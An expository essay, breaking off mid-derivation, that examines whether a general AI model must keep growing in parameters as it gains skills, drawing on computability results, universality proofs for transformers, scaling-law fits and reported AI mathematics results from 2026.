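# Must an AI model keep growing as its abilities widen? Model size, capacity and new skills

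## The argument that a general model must keep growing

A general-purpose AI model is one program that people use for many kinds of work, such as translating, writing code, proving theorems and answering questions about law. The growth argument is that no such model can contain a formulation of every problem, so it must get larger each time it takes on new formulas, strategies or skills. If this is true, wider ability will always require more memory, chips and electricity, and a model of fixed size will eventually lose an old ability for each new one it gains. If it is false, a fixed-size model may keep learning for a long time.

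The models discussed here are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that series are called parameters. In a language model, the input is text, split into words or parts of words called tokens, and the output is a probability for each token that might come next. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's predictions with real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data or tasks. Designers fix the number of parameters in advance, and neither training nor fine-tuning ordinarily changes it. A network that has learned French and chess therefore takes up as much memory as it did when its parameters were random, so the claim that a model must eventually grow as it learns more needs a separate argument.

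### The premises

In steps, the argument is this:

1. Different problems need different formulations. A formulation is the way a solver sets a problem up: the possible states, the allowed moves and the test of success.
2. Each formulation takes up room in the model that uses it.
3. A model with a fixed number of parameters has a finite amount of room.
4. Therefore a model can widen its abilities only by getting larger.

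This notion of a formulation comes from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who gave an account of "well-structured" problems in 1973. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) takes up that account. In chess, the states are the board positions, the moves are those the rules allow, and the test is checkmate.

The last step doesn't follow from the premises. A model with finite room has to grow only once that room is full, and the premises don't establish how much room a formulation takes, whether several can share it, or how many problems one formulation covers. A pocket calculator, as Roitblat remarks, can solve a nearly infinite number of problems, and its circuits never grow. He uses the例 example to warn that generality should be measured by the types of problem a solver can handle, not by the number of problems. The example also shows that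 a model's size has to keep pace, at most, with the number of types of problem it can solve, which may rise far more slowly than the number of problems.

A model must keep growing only if there is some ability that a network of its present size could not acquire by any training. Whether it can keep growing is a separate question, which depends on the supply of chips, electricity, training text and money. Companies may enlarge their models because this is the cheapest way to improve performance, even though another way exists, so a list of ever larger models is weak evidence that growth is necessary. If growth is necessary but nobody can afford it, abilities will stop widening.

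"Growing" also has several senses. A model may store more parameters, or it may use more of them to process each token. These two numbers differ in a mixture of experts, a network with many parts of which only a few process any one token. Or the network may stay the same while the system around it gains more documents to look up, more programs to run, longer notes, or more copies of the model working in parallel. The growth argument concerns the model itself, above all its stored parameters, so accepting that something has to grow does not mean accepting the argument.

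### Expert systems and Cyc

Symbolic AI systems fit the premises almost perfectly. Most researchers worked on them in the early decades of AI, and developers had to write out every rule, fact and structure by hand, as Ben Dickson recounts in VentureBeat. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s were collections of if-then rules that engineers drew from interviews with specialists, such as "if the patient has these symptoms and this test result, suspect that infection". Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984, applied the method to common sense. Its staff spent decades entering statements that people don't normally write down, such as "an object cannot be in two places at once".

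A system of this sort gets larger as its knowledge expands, because each new rule is a new entry in the store. Where there are no relevant entries, the system has no basis for a conclusion. But the program that draws conclusions from the rules does not have to grow, since it can work the same way over a hundred rules or a million.

Neural networks store what they learn differently. Training spreads each thing learned over many parameters, and each parameter plays a part in many things, so the design of a network does not reveal how many parameters a new rule will cost. The cost might be large, or close to nothing. Cyc shows that a system can be built 

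 in which every rule adds to the total. Whether a neural network is such a system is a matter for measurement.

### One formulation for every problem

Roitblat, a data scientist, gives the fullest defence of the premise that different problems need different formulations. He argues that language models only seem to do without them, because people have already solved the hard part by recasting every task as learning patterns in language. He lists what humans contribute, including the training data, the number and types of layers, the representation of words as tokens, the training task, the feedback, the prompt and ten other items. He credits the machine only with adjusting parameters, and calls this imbalance "anthropogenic debt".

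Roitblat's main example is a puzzle about a checkerboard with two opposite corner squares removed. These have the same colour, and 62 squares remain. The task is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover them. One approach is to search through possible arrangements, of which a full board has more than 12 million. The other is to notice that every domino covers one square of each colour, while the damaged board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes cannot cover it. The same reasoning immediately gives the answer for larger boards. Roitblat calls this an insight problem because no series of small improvements leads to the solution, and the solver has to restructure the problem. He argues that current models cannot switch from one approach to another unless their designers built in both, and that they can repeat a published insight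 but could not solve an insight problem to which nobody knows the answer.

None of this is an argument for larger models. Roitblat does not claim that networks run out of capacity. VentureBeat reports that when Dickson asked him about newer research directions, he replied that they all still involved navigating "within a pre-structured space". He regarded the large language models of the time as impressive models of word sequences and no more. If he is right, adding another trillion parameters would not solve the problem. The checkerboard example even counts against the premise that wider ability requires more capacity. The colour argument can be stated in one sentence, and it replaces a separate search for every size of board. A solver that could find such formulations itself would not need to store them all beforehand.

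### Finite resources and the case for specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also defend the premise of finite room in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that if a learner spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a learner that concentrates on a finite set of tasks will do better on that set. They add that tasks can compete for the same parameters and harm one another (negative transfer). They also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems. As Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) put it in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, these theorems force any learner that beats chance in some environments to underperform in others.

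They conclude that AI developers should build specialised systems. In their view, the system that predicts how proteins fold should not also do laundry, and developers should measure progress by how fast a system learns a new task. For jobs that need several abilities, they would combine specialist models into a larger system, and engineers would design how the models work together. The larger system would grow with each model added, even if no individual model grew.

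Roitblat says that problems differ in kind and that no single formulation will work for all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues say that resources are finite and that tasks compete for them. Neither Roitblat nor Goldfeder and colleagues make the whole growth argument, because they don't conclude that a general model must get larger as it learns.

The reasoning about shares of energy also has a gap. It treats effort spent on one task as lost to all the others. But Goldfeder and colleagues grant that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure, and to that extent effort on one task also benefits the others. Nobody needs a model for infinitely many tasks, and a limit at infinity does not show what resources a finite, overlapping set of tasks would require.

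The paper followed a public dispute between Yann LeCun, one of its four authors, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast in late 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that humans only seem general to themselves. Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. As The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he argued that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything a Turing machine can compute, given enough time, memory and data. He counted both brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines.

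Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans are neither universal nor general. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every computable environment. General intelligence, as Hassabis seems to use the term, would mean being able to adapt to any computable task, given time and resources. Even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which the paper does not concede, finite memory, time and attention limit them to a tiny fraction of possible problems. People feel general because they cannot see their blind spots. LeCun called the dispute largely a matter of words, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*, and both sides do accept that a finite system cannot do everything well.

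They differ over what to hold fixed. Hassabis allows "enough memory", and in a Turing machine the memory is a tape outside the machine's table of rules. The tape may have to get longer as the problems get harder, while the table stays the same. His defence of generality therefore permits growth, but does not require the network's parameters to grow.

### New formulations in mathematics in 2026

Roitblat's claim that models could not solve insight problems with no known answer has since been tested on a problem Paul Erdős raised in 1946. He asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős showed that a square grid gives slightly more than $n$ pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that the maximum is $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

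In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof, and Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. The proof shows that, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, there are arbitrarily large sets of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ unit distances. Their version gives an $\varepsilon$ of about $6 \times 10^{-38}$, which is tiny but enough to disprove the conjecture, since any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ would contradict it.

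The disproof depended on reformulating the problem. Erdős's grid consists of the complex numbers $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. The model instead used a sequence of number fields of increasing degree, and its written reasoning includes the line "Number fields deserve a closer look". The integers of each of these richer number systems form a lattice in a space of many dimensions. With suitable scaling, such a lattice has many elements of absolute value one in every coordinate. Shifting a lattice point by one of these elements gives a new point exactly one unit away in each coordinate. The proof takes the lattice points within a bounded window and projects them onto a single coordinate, which is a plane, preserving these unit distances.

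This is hard to reconcile with the view that a model cannot leave the approach its designers gave it. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) notes that the system was a general-purpose reasoning model that nobody had designed for mathematics. That is also a difficulty for advocates of specialist models, although a specialist of the same size might still have done better. Roitblat could reply with another of his arguments, that success on a test never reveals the method behind it. That argument is weaker here than against a benchmark with published answers. Perhaps most experts believed the conjecture, so there was no solution to repeat, and mathematicians could examine the proof line by line.

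Alon and colleagues qualify the achievement by showing that most of the ingredients were already in the literature, and that other mathematicians had used sequences of number fields for other constructions. The new step was to let the degree grow without limit in this problem. The model changed the formulation by making known tools work where nobody else had, but it did not invent a formulation from nothing. It was also given a well-structured problem, with an exact statement and a definite test of success, so the result does not answer Roitblat's doubts about ill-structured problems, such as what to do about climate change.

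On 6 October OpenAI released a larger batch of results, covering 372 of the 4,000 open problems it had posed to an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. The paper puts the share with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics, at 42%. The Hindustan Times, in *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), counted 127 problems with such code, about a third. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs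 and repaired fourteen, and nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

That last doubt is serious. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes proof does not match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution. The unit distance result, which mathematicians have worked through themselves, remains much better evidence than the October total.

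If even a good part of that total holds up, one model has solved problems in algebra, geometry, probability and logic without gaining a parameter between one problem and the next. This is evidence against the crudest form of the growth argument, in which every change of formulation requires more capacity. A weaker form could still be true, since a network may need a certain size before it can do such work at all. OpenAI's statement gives no parameter count, and the company has not released data on the problems the model failed to solve, so it is unclear whether it lacked capacity, time or the right idea.

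*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system whose stock of notes grew while its model's parameters stayed the same. The team ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a multi-agent framework, without internet access, on the unit distance problem. Over 15 rounds, the framework carried partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. The resulting 22-page draft arrived at the central architecture of OpenAI's disproof. The team already knew of the disproof, so the run was not a discovery in the ordinary sense.

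### The claims to test

The growth argument bundles together several claims about networks, and they could easily have different answers.

One argument for continued growth concerns facts, which here means items of knowledge that nobody can derive from other knowledge, such as a stranger's date of birth. According to this argument, every new fact uses up some of a network's capacity, the most information that a network of its size can store, so a full network must either grow or forget.

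The argument also claims that skills use up capacity as facts do. A skill is a procedure that applies to many inputs, such as long division or the colour argument for dominoes. If one small procedure covers an unlimited number of cases, skills may need much less capacity than facts, and a model could widen its abilities a great deal before its size became the limit.

A network might also have to grow before it is full if abilities that use the same parameters damage one another (an effect known as interference) and only additional parameters could separate them.

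The remaining claim is that nothing can substitute for parameters. A model can spend longer on a question by writing out its reasoning before it answers, or it can look things up in documents outside the network. If these methods can replace additional parameters, a system may keep gaining abilities while its network stays the same size. Much of the growth argument would still hold, however, if they work only for networks that are already large.

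## What mathematics requires of a universal problem-solver

A model of fixed size can store only a finite amount of information, and the limit can be calculated. A model with $P$ parameters, each stored in $p$ bits, is a string of $b = pP$ bits, so it has $2^b$ possible states. To store an arbitrary message of $m$ bits so that someone can recover it exactly, the model needs a different state for each of the $2^m$ possible messages, so $m$ cannot be larger than $b$. A model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each can therefore hold at most 16 billion bits of arbitrary information, or two gigabytes, however its developers train it. Experiments are needed to measure how close trained networks come to this limit.

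The bound applies to arbitrary information, and much of what people want from a model isn't arbitrary. A short program can generate the first billion binary digits of π, for example. Most messages have no such program. There are $2^m$ messages of $m$ bits but fewer than $2^{m-k}$ programs shorter than $m-k$ bits, and each program produces at most one message. Compression can therefore save more than $k$ bits on fewer than one message in $2^k$, which is fewer than one in a thousand when $k$ is 10.

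For facts such as strangers' dates of birth, the counting bound supports the growth argument almost as it stands, because a list of them is close to an arbitrary message. The bound settles very little about skills, because it doesn't show how many bits a skill takes. Long division, for example, is more like the digits of π, which a short program can generate.

### Legg's theorem

The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length lets a program in one language run in another. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) uses this measure to work out how large a general predictor has to be.

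Legg considers infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the symbols so far and guesses the next one, much as a language model does with tokens. The predictor has learned a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. Legg lets the predictor use as much time, memory and data as it needs.

Even so, for every predictor $p$ there is a sequence that it always gets wrong. To build it, run $p$ before any symbols have appeared and write down the opposite of its guess. Then run $p$ on that symbol, write down the opposite of the new guess, and carry on in the same way:

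$$x_{n+1} = 1 - p(x_1 x_2 \dots x_n)$$

If a predictor first guesses 0 and then always repeats the last symbol, the construction produces the simple sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A slightly better predictor would learn this sequence, but the same construction yields another one that defeats it. Random guessing doesn't help either, because the generating program can simulate the predictor and choose the symbol that the predictor is least likely to guess.

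A program for the inverted sequence needs only a copy of the predictor $p$ and a few lines that flip each guess, so the description length of the sequence is at most $K(p) + c$, where $K(p)$ is the description length of $p$ and $c$ is a constant. Suppose that $p$ can learn every sequence of description length up to $n$. Since $p$ cannot learn the inverted sequence, that sequence's description length must be greater than $n$. Therefore $K(p) + c > n$, so the description length of $p$ must be at least about $n$.

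Any predictor of fixed size fails on some sequence only slightly more complex than itself, so a predictor for all sequences up to a higher level of complexity must be bigger. This is the closest mathematics comes to proving that a model must grow as its abilities widen.

### How little a general predictor needs

The same paper also contains results that count against the growth argument. Legg shows that a single predictor of description length $n + O(\log n)$ is enough for all sequences of description length up to $n$. The natural method is to run every program of up to $n$ bits and copy the next symbol from one whose output has matched so far. But some programs run forever without producing another symbol, and no general method can identify them, so the predictor cannot determine how long to wait.

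Legg gets around this by building into the predictor the number $h$ of programs of up to $n$ bits that generate infinite sequences. The predictor runs all the programs in parallel and stops waiting once $h$ of them have produced enough symbols. There are $2^{n+1}-1$ strings of up to $n$ bits, so $h$ takes only about $n + 1 + 2\log_2(n+1)$ bits to write down. For $n = 100$, that is about 114 bits, plus a fixed amount of code.

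Legg also proves that for every $n$ there is an individual sequence, of description length close to $n$, that no predictor shorter than $n$ bits can learn. One hard sequence may therefore require about as large a predictor as the whole collection does. If the solver can search, the size it needs depends on the hardest single problem, not on the number of problems. Such a solver can construct a formulation when it needs one, so the second premise of the growth argument, that each formulation takes up room in the model, does not hold for it.

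Some very small predictors can learn sequences far more complex than themselves. A short program that looks for a repeating block will eventually learn any repeating sequence, even if the block consists of a million random bits. Describing such a sequence takes about a million bits, but the predictor doesn't have to contain them because it can read them from the sequence.

A single predictor of constant size learns every sequence for which some program can produce the $n$th symbol in fewer than $2^n$ steps, for all large $n$. After seeing $n$ symbols, the predictor runs all programs of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each and predicts with the first program whose output matches those symbols. The sequences that require a large predictor are therefore extremely slow to compute. By the hundredth symbol, the limit of $2^n$ is more than $10^{30}$ steps.

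No real model has that much time, and Legg notes that the inverting construction still works when one counts computation as well as length. For any predictor with a time limit, there is a sequence it always gets wrong, and computing that sequence takes only slightly longer than computing the predictor's own guesses. But a longer time limit may solve such a case without any increase in size.

Legg's construction also depends on the predictor having to answer every time. *Universal probability-free prediction* (Vovk and Pavlovic, 2016) studies systems that may abstain. Each system is a list of "laws", each forbidding certain observations, and a user who can tolerate $N$ errors relies on the first $N$ laws. The paper builds a universal system by interleaving the laws of all possible systems. The first $cN$ laws of the universal system rule out everything that the first $N$ laws of another system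 rule out, where $c$ depends on the other system but not on $N$. The universal system is less useful than it sounds because $c$ roughly doubles with each place in the list of systems, and a prohibition may take arbitrarily long to appear.

### A table against a search

Suppose a job requires one million formulas of 100 bits each, with nothing in common. A solver could store them all in a table, which would take $10^8$ bits, or 12.5 megabytes. It could instead use a tiny search program that tries every program of up to 100 bits until one works. Another million such formulas would double the size of the table but leave the search program unchanged.

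But there are $2^{101}-1$ programs of up to 100 bits, or about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need some 80,000 years to test them all, which is far too long to be worth saving 12.5 megabytes. The growth argument is wrong about what is possible, but it is good practical advice for formulas without common structure.

The search also needs a way to recognise the right formula. A definite test of success, such as checkmate, is enough. If the only evidence is a series of yes-or-no observations, it takes at least about 100 of them to single out one candidate from so many. An ill-structured problem may have no test, in which case no amount of searching will help.

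Most formulas that people use do have something in common. Suppose each of the million formulas combines three building blocks from a stock of 1,000, and each block takes 100 bits. The stock takes up $10^5$ bits, a thousandth of the size of the table. There are $10^9$ ordered combinations of three blocks, which a computer testing a million per second could get through in about 17 minutes. Such a solver stores the blocks and searches their combinations, unlike a table or a blind search. It has to grow when a problem needs a new block, but not when a new combination of old blocks is enough. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why how much a model must grow to gain a new skill depends on what it already contains.

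### From description length to parameters

Legg's results are about learning in the limit. The predictor may make any finite number of mistakes before it learns a sequence, and there may be no way to tell when it has made the last one. The number $h$ exists for every $n$, but no general procedure can compute it. Legg also shows that in any consistent formal system of mathematics, once $n$ is above some threshold, no particular predictor can be proved to learn all sequences up to complexity $n$. He puts the threshold on the order of 1,000 for reasonable systems, and concludes that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental.

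All these results hold only up to a constant, which makes them uninformative when $n$ is small. They are also about description length, which can be very different from the number of parameters. A network with a trillion parameters, all zero, has a tiny description length. However many parameters a trained network has, its description is no longer than its training code, data and random seed together, if these reproduce it exactly.

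The comparison does work in one direction, because a model's description length cannot be much greater than the number of bits needed to store it. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up two terabytes. Legg's theorem implies that such a model fails on some sequence whose shortest program is about that long, though it doesn't guarantee that the model succeeds on anything simpler. But no formula or strategy that a person has written out is close to two terabytes long, so the theorem gives no reason to think that the next skill will require a larger model.

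### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues base part of their case for specialised systems on the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which all learning algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems. Suppose a learner has seen some labelled examples and must guess three more yes-or-no labels. The labels have eight possible combinations. If all eight are equally likely whatever the examples were, every method gets 1.5 labels right on average, including one that ignores the examples.

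This result depends entirely on the assumption of equal likelihood. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that the assumption makes the training data worthless as evidence. After a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the assumption absurd for real situations. They concede that it is circular to defend learning from experience on the grounds that it has worked before. They instead assume some general bias towards structure in the world and a preference for the simplest theory that fits the data, from which one can prove that learning works.

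The counting bound shows that nearly all possible ways of labelling a large set of objects are incompressible, so they contain no pattern to learn. The average is therefore mostly over these patternless labellings. Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. If this is right, a general model can do well on a wide range of real problems and do correspondingly worse on noise that nobody asks it to predict.

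A simpler objection to the growth argument is that the theorem applies to algorithms of every size. Averaged over all possible problems, a model with a trillion parameters does no better than one with a thousand, so the theorem is no reason to build the larger one.

### One fixed transformer and the right prompt

Most language models are transformers, networks that produce each new token by combining information from the tokens before it. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that a single transformer of finite size can compute every computable function if it receives the right prompt, meaning the text placed before the input. The same transformer is used for all functions, and each function has one prompt that works for every input, however long.

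The proof uses a simple imaginary computer with two tapes of 0s and 1s. Its instructions move along a tape, write a symbol, jump to another instruction depending on the current symbol, or halt. Any computable function has a program in this language, and the prompt encodes that program in an alphabet of 23 tokens. For example, a program of a few dozen instructions can check whether brackets are balanced. The transformer then runs the program, writing each step as one or a few tokens. It has no separate memory for the tapes, so it works out their current contents from this record.

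Qiu and colleagues observe that the transformer cannot have memorised the functions, because there are infinitely many of them and it has finitely many parameters, each with finitely many bits. This is the counting bound again, and the result is compatible with it because the information that specifies each function is in the prompt. The fixed transformer and the prompt together amount to a program for the function, so the prompt's length must be at least about the function's description length.

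A function that takes $t$ steps on a standard theoretical computer takes the transformer up to about $t \log t$ written steps. This slowdown is modest, but a calculation that was already hopelessly long remains so. The transformer also needs more numerical precision as the written record gets longer, because it has to tell apart numbers that are closer and closer together. The required precision grows with the logarithm of the input length and running time. By the bounds in the proof, a record of a trillion tokens requires roughly 200 bits per number, while current models typically compute with 16 or fewer.

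*Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) criticises many proofs that a model is a universal problem-solver for letting the precision, or the amount of text the model can read at once (its context window), increase with the length of the problem. These proofs therefore describe a family of ever larger models, whereas people use a single fixed one. With a fixed window, what the system can compute depends on how the surrounding software handles text that no longer fits. If the software replaces old text with a summary, the system can do only what a computer with a constant amount of memory can do. If it keeps a queue, adding new tokens at one end and moving the window along, the usable memory grows in proportion to the input. More elaborate methods can make the system fully general, but if the software can itself run arbitrary programs, the system is fully general with any model.

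The growth in precision, at least, is avoidable. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) constructed a transformer with a fixed number of parameters at fixed precision. Its context window needs to be only as long as the memory the calculation uses. For longer problems, an explicit formula changes how the transformer encodes the distance between tokens, and all other parameters stay the same. The first version needed many written steps for each step of the original calculation, but Li and Wang later reduced that overhead sharply in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025).

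Without some such adjustment, a fixed transformer cannot handle problems of every length. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that no single transformer of finite precision can do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length, even if it writes out its reasoning. They also proved that transformers in a loop, with an outside memory and a few simple tools for reading and writing it, can carry out any computation. In this construction, the transformers get wider as the rule table of the machine they imitate gets longer. But if they imitate a universal machine, which reads other machines' programs as data, one fixed width is enough for any computation.

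Imitating other networks directly can require a much larger network. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) shows that, for a simplified kind of transformer, one fixed network can reproduce any network of a given shape if only its embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers, is changed. If each layer has two or more attention heads, the units that draw information from earlier tokens, the universal network's width grows exponentially with the number of layers. It must be several thousand times as wide as the networks it imitates when they have ten layers and two heads per layer. The paper proves that exponential growth is unavoidable for any method that copies the original attention patterns, though not for every conceivable method.

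None of these proofs shows how to find the prompt. Qiu and colleagues prove that a suitable one exists for every computable function, but whoever writes it must already have worked out a procedure for the problem. Roitblat credits this part of the work to people. Li and Wang point out that a fixed transformer could instead run a universal search, a method devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, and then no prompt would have to contain the procedure. Levin's method is as fast as the best possible program up to a constant factor, but that factor doubles with every extra bit in the program's length. For a 100-bit program it is about $10^{30}$, which is no better than the blind search for formulas. Qiu and colleagues also set their transformer's parameters by hand, and their proof does not show that training on text would ever produce such a network.

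## What scaling laws say about adding parameters

Developers have trained the same kind of network at many sizes, so they can measure what extra parameters do. The usual measure is loss, the average error of a model's predictions. For each token in a test text, researchers take $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token given the text before it, and they average the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 14% would have a loss of about 1.97.

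A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to such measurements. The best-known one is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are constants. $E$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can always predict a writer's next word. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from having too little text. Adding parameters shrinks $A/N^{\alpha}$ and does not change the other two terms.

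### How researchers fitted the constants

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.076. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten therefore cuts the loss by about 16%. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens of text takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so on a fixed computing budget a larger model has to train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger models.

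Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) gave different advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and concluded that whenever a model's size doubles, its training text should double too. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 20 per parameter.

Much of the disagreement came from details of method. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), one later team blamed Kaplan's exclusion of the embedding table from the parameter count. Another blamed the computation in the last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and the tuning of the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. The 2025 paper's tests support Hoffmann's advice. The case for very large models in 2020 therefore rested partly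 on choices unrelated to a network's capacity.

Hoffmann's constants also needed correcting. They implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the 20 that Hoffmann's team had used for Chinchilla and had found by two other methods. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the formula again without the original data. They reconstructed 245 of the training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart, then left out five outliers. Their constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter. One of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed that the error arose mainly because the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer.

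| Constant | Original fit (2022) | Re-fit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| $\beta$ | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

With the re-fitted constants, Chinchilla's loss is 1.974, of which $E$ contributes 1.817, the parameter term 0.081 and the data term 0.075. Training a model with ten times the parameters on the same text would divide the parameter term by $10^{0.3478}$, or about 2.2, reducing it to 0.037. The total loss would fall to 1.929, and the typical probability of the correct token would rise from 13.9% to 14.5%. Even infinitely many parameters would only lower the loss to 1.892, because the data term would remain.

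The factor of 2.2 is fairly secure within the range of sizes that Hoffmann's team tested, since the parameter exponent hardly changed in the re-fit. Long extrapolations are much less secure. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and found other constants that match the data at least as well as those from the standard fitting method. At 300 times the largest training budget in each set, the resulting estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread arises because the standard method misses the best fit, but better fitting does not always remove it. In an artificial example, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

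### Training a smaller model for longer

Hoffmann's optimum of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computation. It leaves out the computation needed to use the model, which is roughly $2N$ operations for every token the model processes or generates. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana and Frankle, 2023) examines how to minimise training and inference computation together.

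The re-fitted formula shows why a developer might choose a smaller model. Halving Chinchilla to 35 billion parameters raises the parameter term from 0.081 to 0.104. To keep the total loss the same, the developer has to lower the data term to 0.053 by training on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training then takes about 30% more compute. But once the model is in service, each token takes half as much compute, and the saving offsets the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. A service with a million users, each using 10,000 tokens a day, would reach that point in a little over eight months.

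This means that more training can replace some of a model's parameters but, at least according to the formula, not all of them. A model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters would have a parameter term so large that no amount of text could bring its loss down to Chinchilla's. The growth argument depends on a level of performance having a minimum model size, and this looks like an example. But the 11 billion figure is a long extrapolation, and it holds only for the kind of network, text and training procedure that Hoffmann's team used.

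### When new text runs short

The formula also assumes that developers can always find new text. If they can't, they have to train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) extended the formula to cover this by counting each repetition as a smaller amount of new text. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), their extension has no term for overfitting, which happens when a model memorises details of its training text that don't help with new text.

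Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested the formula in this situation. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million unique tokens, repeating the text as many times as helped. Hoffmann's formula adds the data term separately, so it predicts that going from 100 million to 400 million tokens will lower the loss by the same amount for every size of model. In the experiments, the loss fell more for larger models, because small models cannot make full use of the extra text.

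In experiments by Xu and colleagues, how the models were trained mattered more than how large they were. With standard settings and 100 million tokens, a model with 257 million parameters had a loss of 3.88. The team lowered the loss to 3.42 for a model of the same size by retuning the learning rate, the number of repetitions and above all the weight decay, which steadily pulls every parameter towards zero and discourages memorising. With tuned settings, going from 141 million parameters to 1.4 billion lowered the loss from 3.47 to 3.35, a much smaller gain for ten times the size. The tuned model with 141 million parameters also had a much lower loss than an untuned one with 664 million, which scored 3.82.

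Xu and colleagues' fitted curve implies that even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 3.3 after training on 100 million tokens, barely lower than that of the model with 1.4 billion parameters. With 400 million tokens, the limit would be about 2.8. These experiments are small, and even the largest used thousands of times less text than Chinchilla. But they show that a model can stop improving with size long before it has all the skills people want, because it has run out of text to learn from. A larger model would then need new text or a better way to learn from the text it already has.

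### The quanta model

A scaling law describes how loss changes with size but doesn't explain why. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation that comes close to the growth argument. It suggests that a network learns separate units, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill such as continuing a numbered list. In this model, a network either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful ones first.

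The derivation has three steps. Suppose that predicting a token requires just one quantum, and number the quanta from the most often needed to the least. Michaud and colleagues assume that the $k$th quantum is needed with a frequency that follows a power law:

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

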